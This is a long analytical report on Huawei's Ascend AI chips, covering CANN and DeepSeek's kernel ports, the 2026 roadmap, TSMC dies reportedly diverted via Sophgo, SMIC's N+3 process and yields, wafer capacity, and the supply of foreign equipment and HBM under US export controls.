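More developers have trained models on Ascend since then. In January 2026, the Chinese company Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator that it said it had trained entirely on Ascend. Caijing reported that by September, Huawei counted more than 40 models with "native" training on its chips. The count mixes models of very different sizes, and GLM-Image, at about 16 billion parameters, is much smaller than R1. Shan and Patel wrote in October that, apart from its own Pangu work, Huawei still had no frontier lab to prove that its chips could train or run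 leading models.

### CANN and DeepSeek's kernels

Software probably accounts for much of the difference between the 910C's ratings and DeepSeek's experience. Most AI developers write in a general framework such as PyTorch, which calls "kernels", small programs that each perform one operation on the accelerator. Nvidia and its customers have been tuning kernels for CUDA since 2007, while Huawei first released CANN in 2018. When a kernel is missing or slow on Ascend, a developer has to write a new one, with far fewer examples to learn from.

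Huawei has been trying to get outside developers to share this work. It announced at the MWC Barcelona trade show in 2026 that it had fully open-sourced CANN. According to Huawei's September figures, also in Caijing, 5,200 developers are active each month, and 61% of CANN's developers now come from outside the company. Ascend is also the first Chinese chip offered as an installation option on PyTorch's website.

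DeepSeek is now helping too, and on 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of much of its low-level software. The release included DeepGEMM, which multiplies matrices; FlashMLA, which handles the attention step in DeepSeek's models; and DeepEP, which moves tokens between experts on different chips. It also added Ascend support to TileLang, a language for writing kernels that can run on more than one make of chip. Anyone using DeepSeek's openly available models on Ascend can start from these kernels.

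Analysts disagree about how far this has brought CANN. Epoch AI puts it years behind CUDA and notes that Chinese labs still choose Nvidia hardware when they can get it. Shan and Patel, who wrote after the September release, call the Ascend ecosystem "already mature and well developed" and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's stack by 2028, or even 2027. Epoch AI wrote before the release. Both could be right, since a developer running a DeepSeek model now has excellent kernels, while one trying out a new architecture may still have to write them. The kernels don't show that DeepSeek can now train a frontier model on Ascend, whereas a completed training run would.

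### What the September 2026 roadmap changes

Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's chips would stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. For example, it expected the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200, which arrived four years earlier, in late 2024.

Then, on 17 September 2026, Huawei moved up the next generation:

| | 2025 plan | September 2026 plan |
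|---|---|---|
| 960DT (decode and training) | Q4 2027 | Q1 2027 |
| 960PR (prefill) | Q4 2027 | Q3 2027 |
| 960 SuperPoD | Q4 2027 | Q3 or Q4 2027, depending on cooling |
| 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| 980 | – | 2029 |

How much this narrows the lag depends on the measure. The Atlas 960E is rated at 8 exaFLOPS at FP8 with 4,096 chips, or about 1.95 PFLOPS per chip, almost exactly the same as an H100. If the 960DT arrives in the first quarter of 2027, Huawei will have matched that 2022 chip at FP8 a little over four years later, rather than about five under the old date.

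At FP4 the change could be larger. Huawei's earlier plan, in which each generation doubled the last, implied 4 PFLOPS for the 960 and 8 for the 970. *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the 960PR will have twice the expected FP4 speed, which would bring it to about 8 PFLOPS. It also gives 120 exaFLOPS for the 15,488-chip system, or about 7.7 PFLOPS per chip, which is consistent with that speed. Huawei would then come close to the B200 in the third quarter of 2027, less than three years after the B200's release, but only in this number format and on a chip meant for reading prompts.

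Huawei would be closest to Nvidia in memory. The 960DT will have 288 GB at 9.6 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). That is faster than Blackwell's 8 terabytes per second, but it will arrive a little over two years later. Each chip will also need twice as much scarce HBM as a 950DT.

Huawei will still be behind what Nvidia is selling at the time. Epoch AI expected Nvidia's best chip in 2027 to be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's at FP4, assuming that the 950 would still be Huawei's best for most of the year. The same Nvidia chip would be about 9 times as fast as a 960DT and a little over 4 times as fast as an 8-PFLOPS 960PR. The Nvidia chip's memory would also be more than twice as fast as the 960DT's.

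The later dates have barely changed, and Huawei still plans to release the 970 in 2028. If it arrives at the end of that year, as first announced, it will come almost two years after its predecessor, the 960DT. Nvidia also expects to ship Feynman, its second new generation after Blackwell, in 2028. The large 960 systems are due at most a quarter earlier than planned, and customers who want to train on thousands of 960s at once will probably have to wait for them.

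## How did chips made by TSMC end up inside Ascend processors?

Members of Congress from both parties say that Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, ordered the dies from TSMC in 2023 and 2024 as if they were its own product, and that the dies went to Huawei. Sophgo denies any involvement. Estimates of the total run from over 2 million to nearly 3 million dies, enough to have supplied every 910B and 910C that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025.

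### From a teardown to a blacklisting

TSMC made the die for the original Ascend 910 until September 2020, when the American rule, announced that May, took effect. Both companies say they have done no business with each other since. When the 910B appeared, most observers assumed that SMIC made its die. Shilov noted that it was considerably larger than the 2019 die and thought SMIC's process might fit fewer transistors into the same area.

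In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them, reported that TSMC had made the die in a 910B from one of Huawei's Atlas 300T A2 accelerator cards. heise online's *Surprise* listed three possible explanations: Huawei was using up chips it had bought by 2020, TSMC was still supplying it (directly or through another company), or SMIC had learned to copy TSMC's process more exactly than anyone expected.

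The same month, The Information reported that US regulators had asked TSMC whether it was making chips for Huawei, according to the Taipei Times (2024). TSMC disclosed in its 2024 annual report that it had contacted the American and Taiwanese authorities that October. It told them that one type of chip it made for a customer might have ended up with a restricted company or in that company's products.

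The chip that Sophgo ordered from TSMC matched the one in Huawei's Ascend 910B, according to two people who spoke to Reuters for a story in The Japan Times. TSMC stopped all deliveries to Sophgo, which said it had given TSMC evidence that it had nothing to do with the matter. Huawei denied ever bringing the 910B to market, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*.

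The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, as Verdict reported. The Commerce Department issued its Foundry Due Diligence Rule the same month. Foundries must now presume that any chip they make on a 16 nm or newer process is a restricted AI chip that needs an export licence, unless the customer or the chip qualifies for an exception. Before the rule, a customer could lie to TSMC about what a chip was and who would use it.

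TSMC may not have known the chips were for Huawei. A customer sends a foundry a layout file, which contains the shapes to print on each layer. The foundry checks the file against its manufacturing rules and makes the masks, and nothing in this process identifies the final user, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC says it cannot guarantee that its chips don't end up in China*. Chips also normally end up in other companies' products. For example, Xiaomi's phones use TSMC-made chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek (Taipei Times, 2025). However, TSMC had made Huawei's previous Ascend die, which had a closely related design, and an order for such a large AI die from a little-known company might have prompted more questions.

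Whether the new rule still closes this route is in dispute. It depends on a worldwide licence requirement introduced by the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration said in May 2025 it would not enforce. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, argued in a letter from the committee (2026) that this had again left foundries free to make advanced chips for unvetted intermediaries. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2026), wrote in August 2026 that foundries, including TSMC, had followed the rule as far as his committee knew, but he asked the Commerce Department to confirm that it still applied. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the department, had already testified that supplying a Chinese front company would break US rules in any case.

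### How many dies Huawei got

The lowest estimate comes from CSIS, a Washington think tank. In March 2025 its sources said Huawei had more than 2 million TSMC-made 910B logic dies, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025). A month later Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that TSMC had made nearly 3 million chips matching Sophgo's design. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis report by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), gives a figure of more than 2.9 million.

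These figures are compatible, since "more than 2 million" is a minimum, but they may not be independent. None of the three sources has published order records, and people who follow Chinese chipmaking professionally tend to talk to each other.

SemiAnalysis also estimated that Sophgo bought about $500 million worth of wafers, a figure that Moolenaar repeats in his letter. That is about $170 per working die, which can be roughly checked against wafer prices. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies of 665 mm², the approximate size of the one in the 910C. At $10,000 a wafer, a commonly quoted price for TSMC's 7 nm process, $500 million would buy 50,000 wafers, enough for about 4 million dies. For 2.9 million of them to work, the yield would have to be a little over 70%, which is believable for such a large die on a mature process. The two SemiAnalysis figures are therefore consistent,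 but because they come from the same firm, their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

A 910B uses one die and a 910C uses two, so the 2.9 million dies could make at most 1.45 million 910Cs. TrendForce writes that about 75% of 910Cs "have completed the advanced packaging process", which could mean that a quarter of them fail during packaging. In that case, the dies would make about 1.09 million working 910Cs.

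Patel and colleagues call this stock Huawei's "die bank" and credit it with supplying the company through 2024 and 2025. By their count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Those chips need roughly 2 million dies. The bank could have supplied all of them, even if a quarter of the packages failed, although they think some of the dies came from SMIC.

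In September 2025, the stockpile of TSMC-made dies was expected to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Any leftover dies can't be used in Huawei's newer accelerators, because the 950 has a different, smaller compute die.

### How a teardown identifies a foundry

A chip's designer decides which transistors to connect, but the foundry decides how to build the transistors and wires, and it builds them in much the same way for every customer on a given process. The analysts therefore look for features that come from the foundry's process. They remove the packaging, cut through the die or strip it layer by layer, and photograph it under an electron microscope. They measure the spacing of the transistors and of the finest wires, count the metal layers, and note the materials and the shape of each structure. Then they compare these features with those of chips whose maker they already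 know.

When Huawei released the Qingyun L540 laptop, for example, some people speculated that SMIC had reached the 5 nm generation, because nobody could say who had made the laptop's processor, the Kirin 9006C. In *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*, TechInsights reports that the chip has the same stack of metal layers and the same process as the Kirin 9000, a phone processor it had already analysed, and concludes with high confidence that TSMC made it.

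TSMC's chips are harder to tell from SMIC's at 7 nm because SMIC copied an earlier TSMC process. But TechInsights had done it before, when it clearly attributed Huawei's Kirin 9000S phone processor to SMIC. For the 910B, TSMC also told two governments that a customer's chips might have been diverted, which is better evidence than a microscope can provide. The 910B's silicon is therefore very unlikely to be a perfect copy made by SMIC.

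TechInsights (2025) announced in August that it had finished its first analyses of the 910C. In October it said it had found TSMC dies in multiple samples, according to Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). SemiAnalysis went further in a passage quoted on TechPowerUp, saying that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs and that every one of them had TSMC dies.

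A handful of samples can't establish that TSMC made all the Ascend dies of this period. If SMIC made the dies in a share p of all 910Cs, the chance that n randomly chosen chips all have TSMC dies is (1 − p)ⁿ. With five samples and p = 0.45, that chance is still 5%, so five TSMC results would be just about compatible with SMIC having made the dies in almost half of all 910Cs. The samples also weren't random. TechInsights had to use whatever chips it could obtain, and if Huawei used the TSMC dies first, chips bought early would be more likely to contain them.

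A teardown also gives little evidence of when a die was made. Packages often carry a date code, but it records when the package was assembled, so it gives only the latest date the die could have been made. A bare die can sit in storage for years before packaging. A teardown also can't show who ordered or paid for the die. The link to Sophgo came from TSMC's customer records and from the people who spoke to Reuters.

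According to American Affairs, China's commerce ministry has put TechInsights on its Unreliable Entities List for reporting on Huawei designs made at TSMC. This may make future teardowns harder.

### Were the dies left over from 2020?

Some commentators think the TSMC dies are old stock from before the cut-off. KevinK put "from TSMC from 2020" in the title of *TechInsights Teardown*, a thread on the chip-industry forum SemiWiki. If this were right, Huawei would have been using up chips it had bought legally, and there would have been no diversion.

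Stockpiling is a plausible explanation because Huawei has done it with other chips. The package of the Kirin 9006C was dated week 35 of 2020, about two weeks before the cut-off, and Huawei sold the chip in a laptop years later.

The evidence suggests that TSMC made the Ascend dies after the 2020 cut-off. The 910B's die is much larger than the one TSMC was making for Huawei in 2020, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* dates the redesign to after that year's US restrictions. To stockpile the new die before the cut-off, Huawei would have had to finish it and take delivery of millions within four months of the rule's announcement. Moolenaar dates the Sophgo orders to 2023 and 2024. TSMC also reported a customer's chip in October 2024 and stopped deliveries that were still under way. There would have been none to stop if all the dies had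 left Taiwan in 2020.

TechInsights has found TSMC dies in several 910Cs. Before that, in March 2025, Tom's Hardware argued that CSIS had its facts wrong, because Huawei had redesigned the die so that SMIC could make it. That was a reasonable guess about Huawei's plans.

The mix-up over 2020 probably comes from an ambiguous phrase. An article reposted in the SemiWiki thread reports TSMC's confirmation that the dies match ones it made "before the company stopped its shipments". TSMC stopped shipments to Huawei in September 2020 and to Sophgo in October 2024, so a reader can mistake one cut-off for the other. KevinK's post describes the dies as older than the 2020 cut-off and, a few lines later, as made in October 2024.

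### The penalty case against TSMC

In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle the Commerce Department's investigation. US law allows a civil penalty of up to twice the value of the transactions, so $500 million of wafers would give a maximum of about $1 billion.

The penalty could be far lower. The record at the time was $300 million, which the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay in 2023 for selling Huawei more than $1.1 billion worth of drives. At the same ratio, TSMC would pay about $136 million. In June 2026, the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million for shipping sensors and software to Huawei and its affiliates without a licence between 2020 and 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026). Seagate and Bosch supplied Huawei itself, while TSMC supplied Sophgo and maintains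 that a foundry can see little of what happens to its chips after delivery. That might reduce TSMC's penalty, though the strategic importance of the chips might increase it.

The case was still open in August 2026, when Moolenaar wrote that TSMC faced "a potential $1 billion penalty". The department, TSMC, Huawei and Sophgo did not respond to Reuters' requests for comment that month, and the department has not announced a settlement since.

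### Server processors and switches

Patel and colleagues suspect that TSMC made other chips for Huawei too. They think Huawei's processor for data-centre servers, the Kunpeng 930, comes from TSMC's 5 nm process, a generation ahead of the one used for the Ascend dies. They also believe Huawei has used shell companies to get TSMC to make the switch chips that link accelerators in systems such as the CloudMatrix 384, and is stockpiling those chips.

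If they are right, this matters for Ascend even though neither chip is an accelerator. Every switch chip or server processor that TSMC makes leaves SMIC more capacity for Ascend dies, and a CloudMatrix can't run without its switches.

However, the evidence is much weaker than it is for the Ascend dies. Patel and colleagues present both claims as their belief and name no intermediary, and TSMC has not reported any such diversion. Old stock is also a more serious possibility here. TSMC was making 5 nm processors for Huawei in the summer of 2020, so finding its 5 nm process in a Kunpeng 930 would not show that the chip was made after the cut-off. Settling that would require evidence of when Huawei finished the design, which the 910B's redesigned die provides for Ascend.

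### Whose design Huawei took abroad

The layout that TSMC received under Sophgo's name was for Huawei's own Da Vinci die. Huawei had finished the design but had no foundry that could make enough of the dies, so it needed TSMC only to manufacture them.

Huawei was not entirely free to choose between its own design and a copy of Nvidia's. By 2023 it had been working on its Da Vinci architecture for years and had software and customers that depended on it. Sending a copied Nvidia layout to TSMC would also have been risky, because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and would have been more likely than any other foundry to recognise the copy.

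## Can Chinese foundries make Ascend dies without TSMC?

Chinese foundries can make Ascend dies without TSMC, but slowly and with a lot of waste. SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes the Ascend 950 on its N+3 process, according to Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. SMIC does this without the lithography machines that TSMC uses for its most advanced chips, though it still depends on foreign machines. Analysts expected Huawei's stockpile of TSMC dies to run out in 2026. Its supply of logic dies would then depend mostly on how many good ones SMIC can get from each wafer.

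### Printing finer lines than the light allows

A lithography machine shines light through a mask to print a pattern on a light-sensitive coating, and the factory then etches the pattern into the wafer. The smallest pitch it can print (the distance from one line to the next) is 2 × k × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA describes how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process but can't go below 0.25. The best machines SMIC can readily use are deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, with a λ of 193 nm and an NA of 1.35. That gives a minimum pitch of about 71 nm, though in practice factories stay closer to 80 nm. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, but export controls keep EUV machines out of China.

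The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nm apart. To make lines that close together with DUV light, a factory prints coarser ones and multiplies them:

1. The machine prints a row of lines, say 130 nm apart.
2. The factory coats them with a thin film, then etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the lines.
3. It removes the original lines. Two strips of film remain for each one, so the pitch is now 65 nm.
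4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 with the strips in place of the lines, which brings the pitch down to 32.5 nm.

The process is called double patterning if it stops after step 3 and quadruple patterning if it continues through step 4. Ahmad and Wagner inferred from cross-sections of a chip that SMIC uses quadruple patterning for the lowest layer of wires and for the transistors' fins, the thin ridges of silicon that carry the current. The next two layers of wires, at 38 and 40 nm, need only double patterning. TSMC's comparable process, N6, uses some EUV, and the wires in even its lowest layers are far enough apart not to need quadruple patterning.

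Each extra round adds coating and etching, and the factory needs further exposures to cut the long lines into separate wires. Those exposures have to line up with the existing pattern to within a few nanometres, and they take up scanner time. If a layer needs three exposures instead of one, a scanner can finish only about a third as many wafers for that layer, so a factory with a fixed number of scanners makes fewer wafers.

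Extra steps also add defects, which lower yield most for large dies. In the yield formula Y = e^(−AD), Y is the fraction of dies that work, A is the die area, and D is the number of defects per unit area from all steps. If the extra steps added 0.02 defects per square centimetre, about 3% of otherwise good 137 mm² phone chips would be lost, compared with about 12% of 665 mm² accelerator dies.

### Teardowns of the Kirin 9030

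The best evidence about SMIC's N+3 process comes from a phone processor, Huawei's Kirin 9030. SMIC had shipped its first 7 nm-class process, N+1, by 2022, and made Huawei's phone processors on N+2 from 2023. When the Kirin 9030 came out in late 2025, observers disagreed about whether SMIC had reached 5 nm. TechInsights settled the question by opening one. It found a new process, denser than N+2 but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung sell (*SMIC N+3 Confirmed*, 2025).

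In a June 2026 teardown, Ahmad and Wagner compared the Kirin with a cheap MediaTek phone chip made on TSMC's N6. They calculated densities of 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre for SMIC's N+3 and 107.7 million for N6. These figures are for the densest standard circuits each process can print, so an actual chip will usually be less dense. The transistor gates are 57 nm apart in both processes, and the whole 5% difference comes from the height of the rows of circuits, which is 228 nm for SMIC and 240 nm for TSMC. SMIC reduced the height partly by placing each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC doesn't do on N6.

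SMIC has caught up with TSMC's N6 on density, but N6 is several generations old. Nvidia's Rubin GPUs use a TSMC process that, by Epoch AI's figures, has about 224 million transistors per square millimetre, twice as many as SMIC's N+3.

The Kirin does worse on energy efficiency. Its fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core is 20% faster on 1 watt, so Apple's core does more than five times as much work per watt. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better core design and newer TSMC process, so it overstates how far N+3 trails N6. Still, Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC got its density by accepting lower efficiency, looser process control and greater complexity.

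A working phone chip doesn't prove that SMIC can make an accelerator. In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* predicted that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips because yields on their large dies would be too low. By then the 950PR was already in mass production, according to Epoch AI. TechInsights may still be right about the economics, since Huawei could be selling a chip that SMIC makes at a loss. Another of its analyses, *The $100 Billion Question*, identifies smaller dies joined with advanced packaging as a way around the low yields.

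### Why the 950 has smaller dies

The yield formula shows how much a smaller die helps. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137 mm² phone chip, the size of the Kirin 9020, which implies a defect density of −ln(0.7) / 1.37 ≈ 0.26 per square centimetre. The table applies that density to larger dies, using the number of each that fit on a standard 300 mm wafer.

| Die | Area | Yield | Dies on a wafer | Working dies |
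|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor | 137 mm² | 70% | 460 | 320 |
| 950 compute die | About 400 mm² | 35% | 143 | 50 |
| 910C compute die | About 665 mm² | 18% | 80 | 14 |
| Close to the largest possible | 800 mm² | 12% | 65 | 8 |

These yields illustrate the rule and are not measurements of any Ascend chip. The 950 and the 910C each use two dies per package, so in this example a wafer gives enough dies for 25 packages of the 950 but only 7 of the 910C. Part of the gain comes from making a smaller product, since a 950 contains about 40% less compute silicon than a 910C. The rest comes from the smaller dies, which let the wafer yield about twice as much working silicon (50 × 400 mm² compared with 14 × 665 mm²).

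Huawei had less reason to worry about yield with the 910C, because many of its dies came from TSMC, whose process was mature. The 950 relied on a new process at SMIC, and TrendForce still considered N+2 the most stable and highest-yielding of China's advanced processes. Huawei hasn't said why it shrank the dies, but Epoch AI's explanation, that it did so to improve yield, fits the arithmetic well.

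Real yields can be better than the formula predicts, because a defect doesn't always ruin a die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* reports that the 910B's compute die measures 665.61 mm² and appears to have 25 AI cores. Huawei sells it with 24 or fewer switched on, so at least one core can be defective. If we assume the cores cover half of the die, one spare would raise the yield in the example from 18% to about 33%. A die with no defects can still fail, though, because it runs too slowly or needs too much voltage.

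### What yields has SMIC achieved?

Published yield figures come from unnamed sources and are hard to reconcile. In November 2024, Reuters' sources put the 910C's yield at about 20%, while the 910B's was reportedly 50%, according to Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024). Three months later, the Financial Times reported a yield close to 40% for Huawei's latest AI chips, up from 20% a year before, as quoted in Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100*. Huawei was aiming for 60%, which TrendForce (2025) describes as the industry standard for similar chips.

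The reports don't make clear whether "yield" means the share of dies that work or the share of finished packages that work, which also depends on memory and assembly. The 910B and 910C use the same kind of die, so a difference between 50% and 20% would be strange if both figures described dies from the same factory. The difference would make more sense if the 910C's figure included failures in joining two dies and eight stacks of memory. All these reports were also based on the assumption that SMIC was making the dies, but teardowns have since found TSMC dies in many of the chips.

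If SMIC's yield for a 665 mm² die really was 40%, its defect density was about 0.14 per square centimetre, and 58% of 400 mm² dies would work. If the yield was 20%, the density was about 0.24, and 38% would work. N+3 is a different process, so its defect density could be higher or lower than either figure.

The experience of Cambricon, another Chinese AI chip designer, supports the lower yield estimates. Four of every five chips SMIC makes for it are reportedly defective, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500000 AI chips in 2026*.

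### After the 950

Huawei won't get much help from denser processes in the next few years. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 960 to use N+3 again, although Huawei has promised at least twice the 950's speed. Most of the improvement would have to come from larger dies or more of them, so each 960 could use about twice as much wafer area as a 950.

The 970 will probably move to N+4. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that this process could reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's N5. SMIC would probably have to extend quadruple patterning to more wiring layers to reach that density. Ahmad and Wagner expect this step to be harder and take longer than the one from N+2 to N+3.

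Huawei's longer-term plan is to stack logic dies on top of each other, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first chip to use it, the Kirin 9050 Pro, appeared in a phone in September 2026. Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes an N+3 die bonded to an N+2 die, with most of a processor core's arithmetic on the upper die and its caches directly beneath on the lower one. The vertical connections take up about 8% of the lower die's usable area. Each die measures about 121 mm², and Huawei claims 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million in the Kirin 9030 Pro, according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Huawei divides the transistors in both layers by the area of one, so its figure isn't comparable with N+3's 113 million. Huawei doesn't plan to use the technique in an Ascend until 2030, and yield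 is a good reason to wait. In Epoch AI's example, if the factory bonded dies without testing them first, about half of two-die phone stacks would work, but fewer than 2% of stacks made from two 800 mm² dies would. A large accelerator also produces hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip.

### How many wafers can SMIC make?

Estimates of China's advanced chipmaking capacity differ by more than a factor of two. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative. But according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026), China as a whole was making fewer than 20,000 advanced wafers a month in February 2026 and hoped to reach 100,000 within one to two years.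 Output can be lower than capacity while new machines are being set up, which could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it, because customers were waiting for wafers.

Even the lower figure would be enough for the Ascends Huawei has planned. Tom's Hardware reports a target of about 750,000 950PRs for 2026. At 25 packages per wafer, as in the example above, that would take 30,000 wafers over the year, or 2,500 a month. At half that yield, it would take 5,000 a month, a quarter of the lowest estimate of national output. Patel and colleagues also concluded that SMIC would have enough capacity for Ascend by the end of 2025, and that memory would be the bottleneck.

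But SMIC has other customers for those wafers. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the shortage of this capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than the ability to design chips. Huawei also needs the capacity for its own phones. In the example, a wafer that yields 25 accelerators would yield about 320 phone processors.

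SMIC's recent results suggest that it is busy, but they cover all its products. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company was using 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and telling customers to expect higher prices. In November, SMIC reported record third-quarter revenue of $3.19 billion. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes its co-chief executive on unexpectedly strong demand for AI-related chips, but the examples are power, memory and controller chips, not accelerators.

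New capacity also takes a long time to produce finished chips. Tom's Hardware reports that JP Morgan estimates SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. A 950PR that Huawei finished in March 2026 would have started as a wafer around July 2025. At 5,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have 40,000 in progress at any time, while TSMC would have 15,000. The delay probably slows yield improvements too, because engineers wait longer to see whether a change to an early step has worked.

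SMIC may not remain the only supplier. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories that could eventually produce more than SMIC's comparable lines do now, although it isn't clear who owns them. Patel and colleagues believe Huawei owns and runs its new factories. They estimate that Huawei spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Ahmad and Wagner report that the government has made SMIC license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, a foundry that used to concentrate on older processes. If these factories succeed, sanctions that name only SMIC will limit Ascend less.

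### Foreign machines

All of this production still relies on imported equipment. The Dutch company ASML makes the NXT:1980, a DUV scanner that Patel and colleagues consider perfectly capable of making 7 nm-class chips. As of September 2025, ASML could still sell it to China, including to some SMIC factories. A wafer also passes through machines for coating, etching, implanting and inspection, many of them from American and Japanese suppliers.

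SMIC and other Chinese companies have used gaps in the export controls to stock up on chipmaking machines. When the United States restricts a type of machine, Japan and the Netherlands often take six months to follow, if they follow at all. Chinese companies can place years' worth of orders in the meantime. Patel and colleagues add that neither country had re-export rules to match the American ones, so a restricted machine could reach China through a third country.

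American machines have also reached SMIC through South Korea. On 11 February 2026, the US Commerce Department announced that Applied Materials, a large American toolmaker, would pay $252.5 million over shipments of ion implanters to SMIC and its subsidiaries. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change how well it conducts. According to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials* (2026), the company began building them in the United States, finished them at its South Korean subsidiary and sent them to China without the required licences. The department counted 56 shipments or attempted shipments between November 2020 and July 2022, worth about $126 million. Applied Materials had argued that assembly in South Korea made the machines foreign, but the department rejected this and imposed the maximum penalty, twice the value of the goods.

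The settlement shows that SMIC was still seeking American equipment after the United States had blacklisted it. It doesn't prove that these implanters went into the lines that make Ascend dies, since factories also need implanters to make older chips.

China is trying to replace foreign suppliers, and Huawei has set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, partly to copy their machines. Design software may be further along. Ahmad and Wagner write that Huawei had Chinese design tools before the Kirin 9030, and that it released several phone processors on N+2 and N+3 while cut off from Western tools. Lithography will take longer. Epoch AI doubts that China will produce its own advanced machines before 2030, so SMIC will probably make Ascend dies on foreign scanners until then.

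## How far does Ascend depend on foreign memory?

Ascend has depended on foreign memory at least as heavily as on foreign logic dies. Huawei's best chip of 2025, the 910C, used South Korean high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much of it from a stockpile that Chinese companies built just before an American rule cut off the supply. Huawei puts its own brand names on the memory in its 2026 chips but hasn't disclosed who makes it. Chinese manufacturers were still producing little HBM late in the year.

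### Why memory sets the speed

Memory speed limits decode because the chip rereads the model's weights for every token. A dense model with 70 billion parameters stored as 8-bit numbers fills 70 GB. At 4 terabytes per second, a 950DT needs 17.5 milliseconds to read it all, so a single user gets at most 57 tokens per second. Each token takes about 140 billion operations, two per parameter, which the chip could finish in 0.14 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units would be idle more than 99% of the time. A 950PR has the same arithmetic speed, but its memory runs at 1.6 terabytes per second, so the limit would be 23 tokens per second.

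In prefill, the chip reads each weight once for the whole prompt. A 2,000-token prompt needs about 280 milliseconds of arithmetic, but reading the weights takes only 17.5 milliseconds on a 950DT or 44 on a 950PR, so the 950PR's slower memory adds almost no time.

Serving many users at once makes decode more efficient, since one pass through the weights can produce a token for each of them. With 100 users, the arithmetic in the example takes 14 milliseconds, nearly as long as reading the weights. But the chip also keeps a record of each conversation, called the KV cache, and rereads it for every new token in that conversation. More users therefore need more memory capacity and bandwidth.

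HBM supplies both but is expensive. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* cites an estimate by Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis that HBM accounts for roughly half the cost of manufacturing an Nvidia AI chip.

### Korean memory in the 910C

The teardowns that found TSMC's logic dies in the 910C also found HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix, in separate samples of the chip. Bloomberg Law described the memory as an older generation, and the chip's specifications fit HBM2E. The 910C's eight stacks provide 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s in total, or 16 GB and 400 GB/s each. That bandwidth is higher than HBM2's and about half that of HBM3, the generation after HBM2E. Nvidia's Blackwell chips use the still newer HBM3E.

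Huawei could use stacks from either Samsung or SK Hynix because HBM follows an industry standard. The teardowns don't show who sold the stacks to Huawei. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sold HBM to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. SK Hynix says it hasn't supplied Huawei since 2020 (Stan, 2026, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says*). That is consistent with the teardown if SK Hynix's stacks also reached Huawei through other companies.

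### The December 2024 rule

CSIS notes that the American controls of 2022 and 2023 still let Chinese firms buy huge amounts of HBM. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, changed this. It took effect on 2 December 2024, but HBM sellers had until 31 December to comply.

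According to the law firm Covington (2024), the new controls also cover foreign-made stacks, including South Korean ones, through the kind of foreign direct product rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC. The controls apply to buyers in China and to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, so Huawei can't avoid them by buying through a subsidiary in, say, Vietnam. Sellers can apply for a licence, but the department's policy is to refuse by default.

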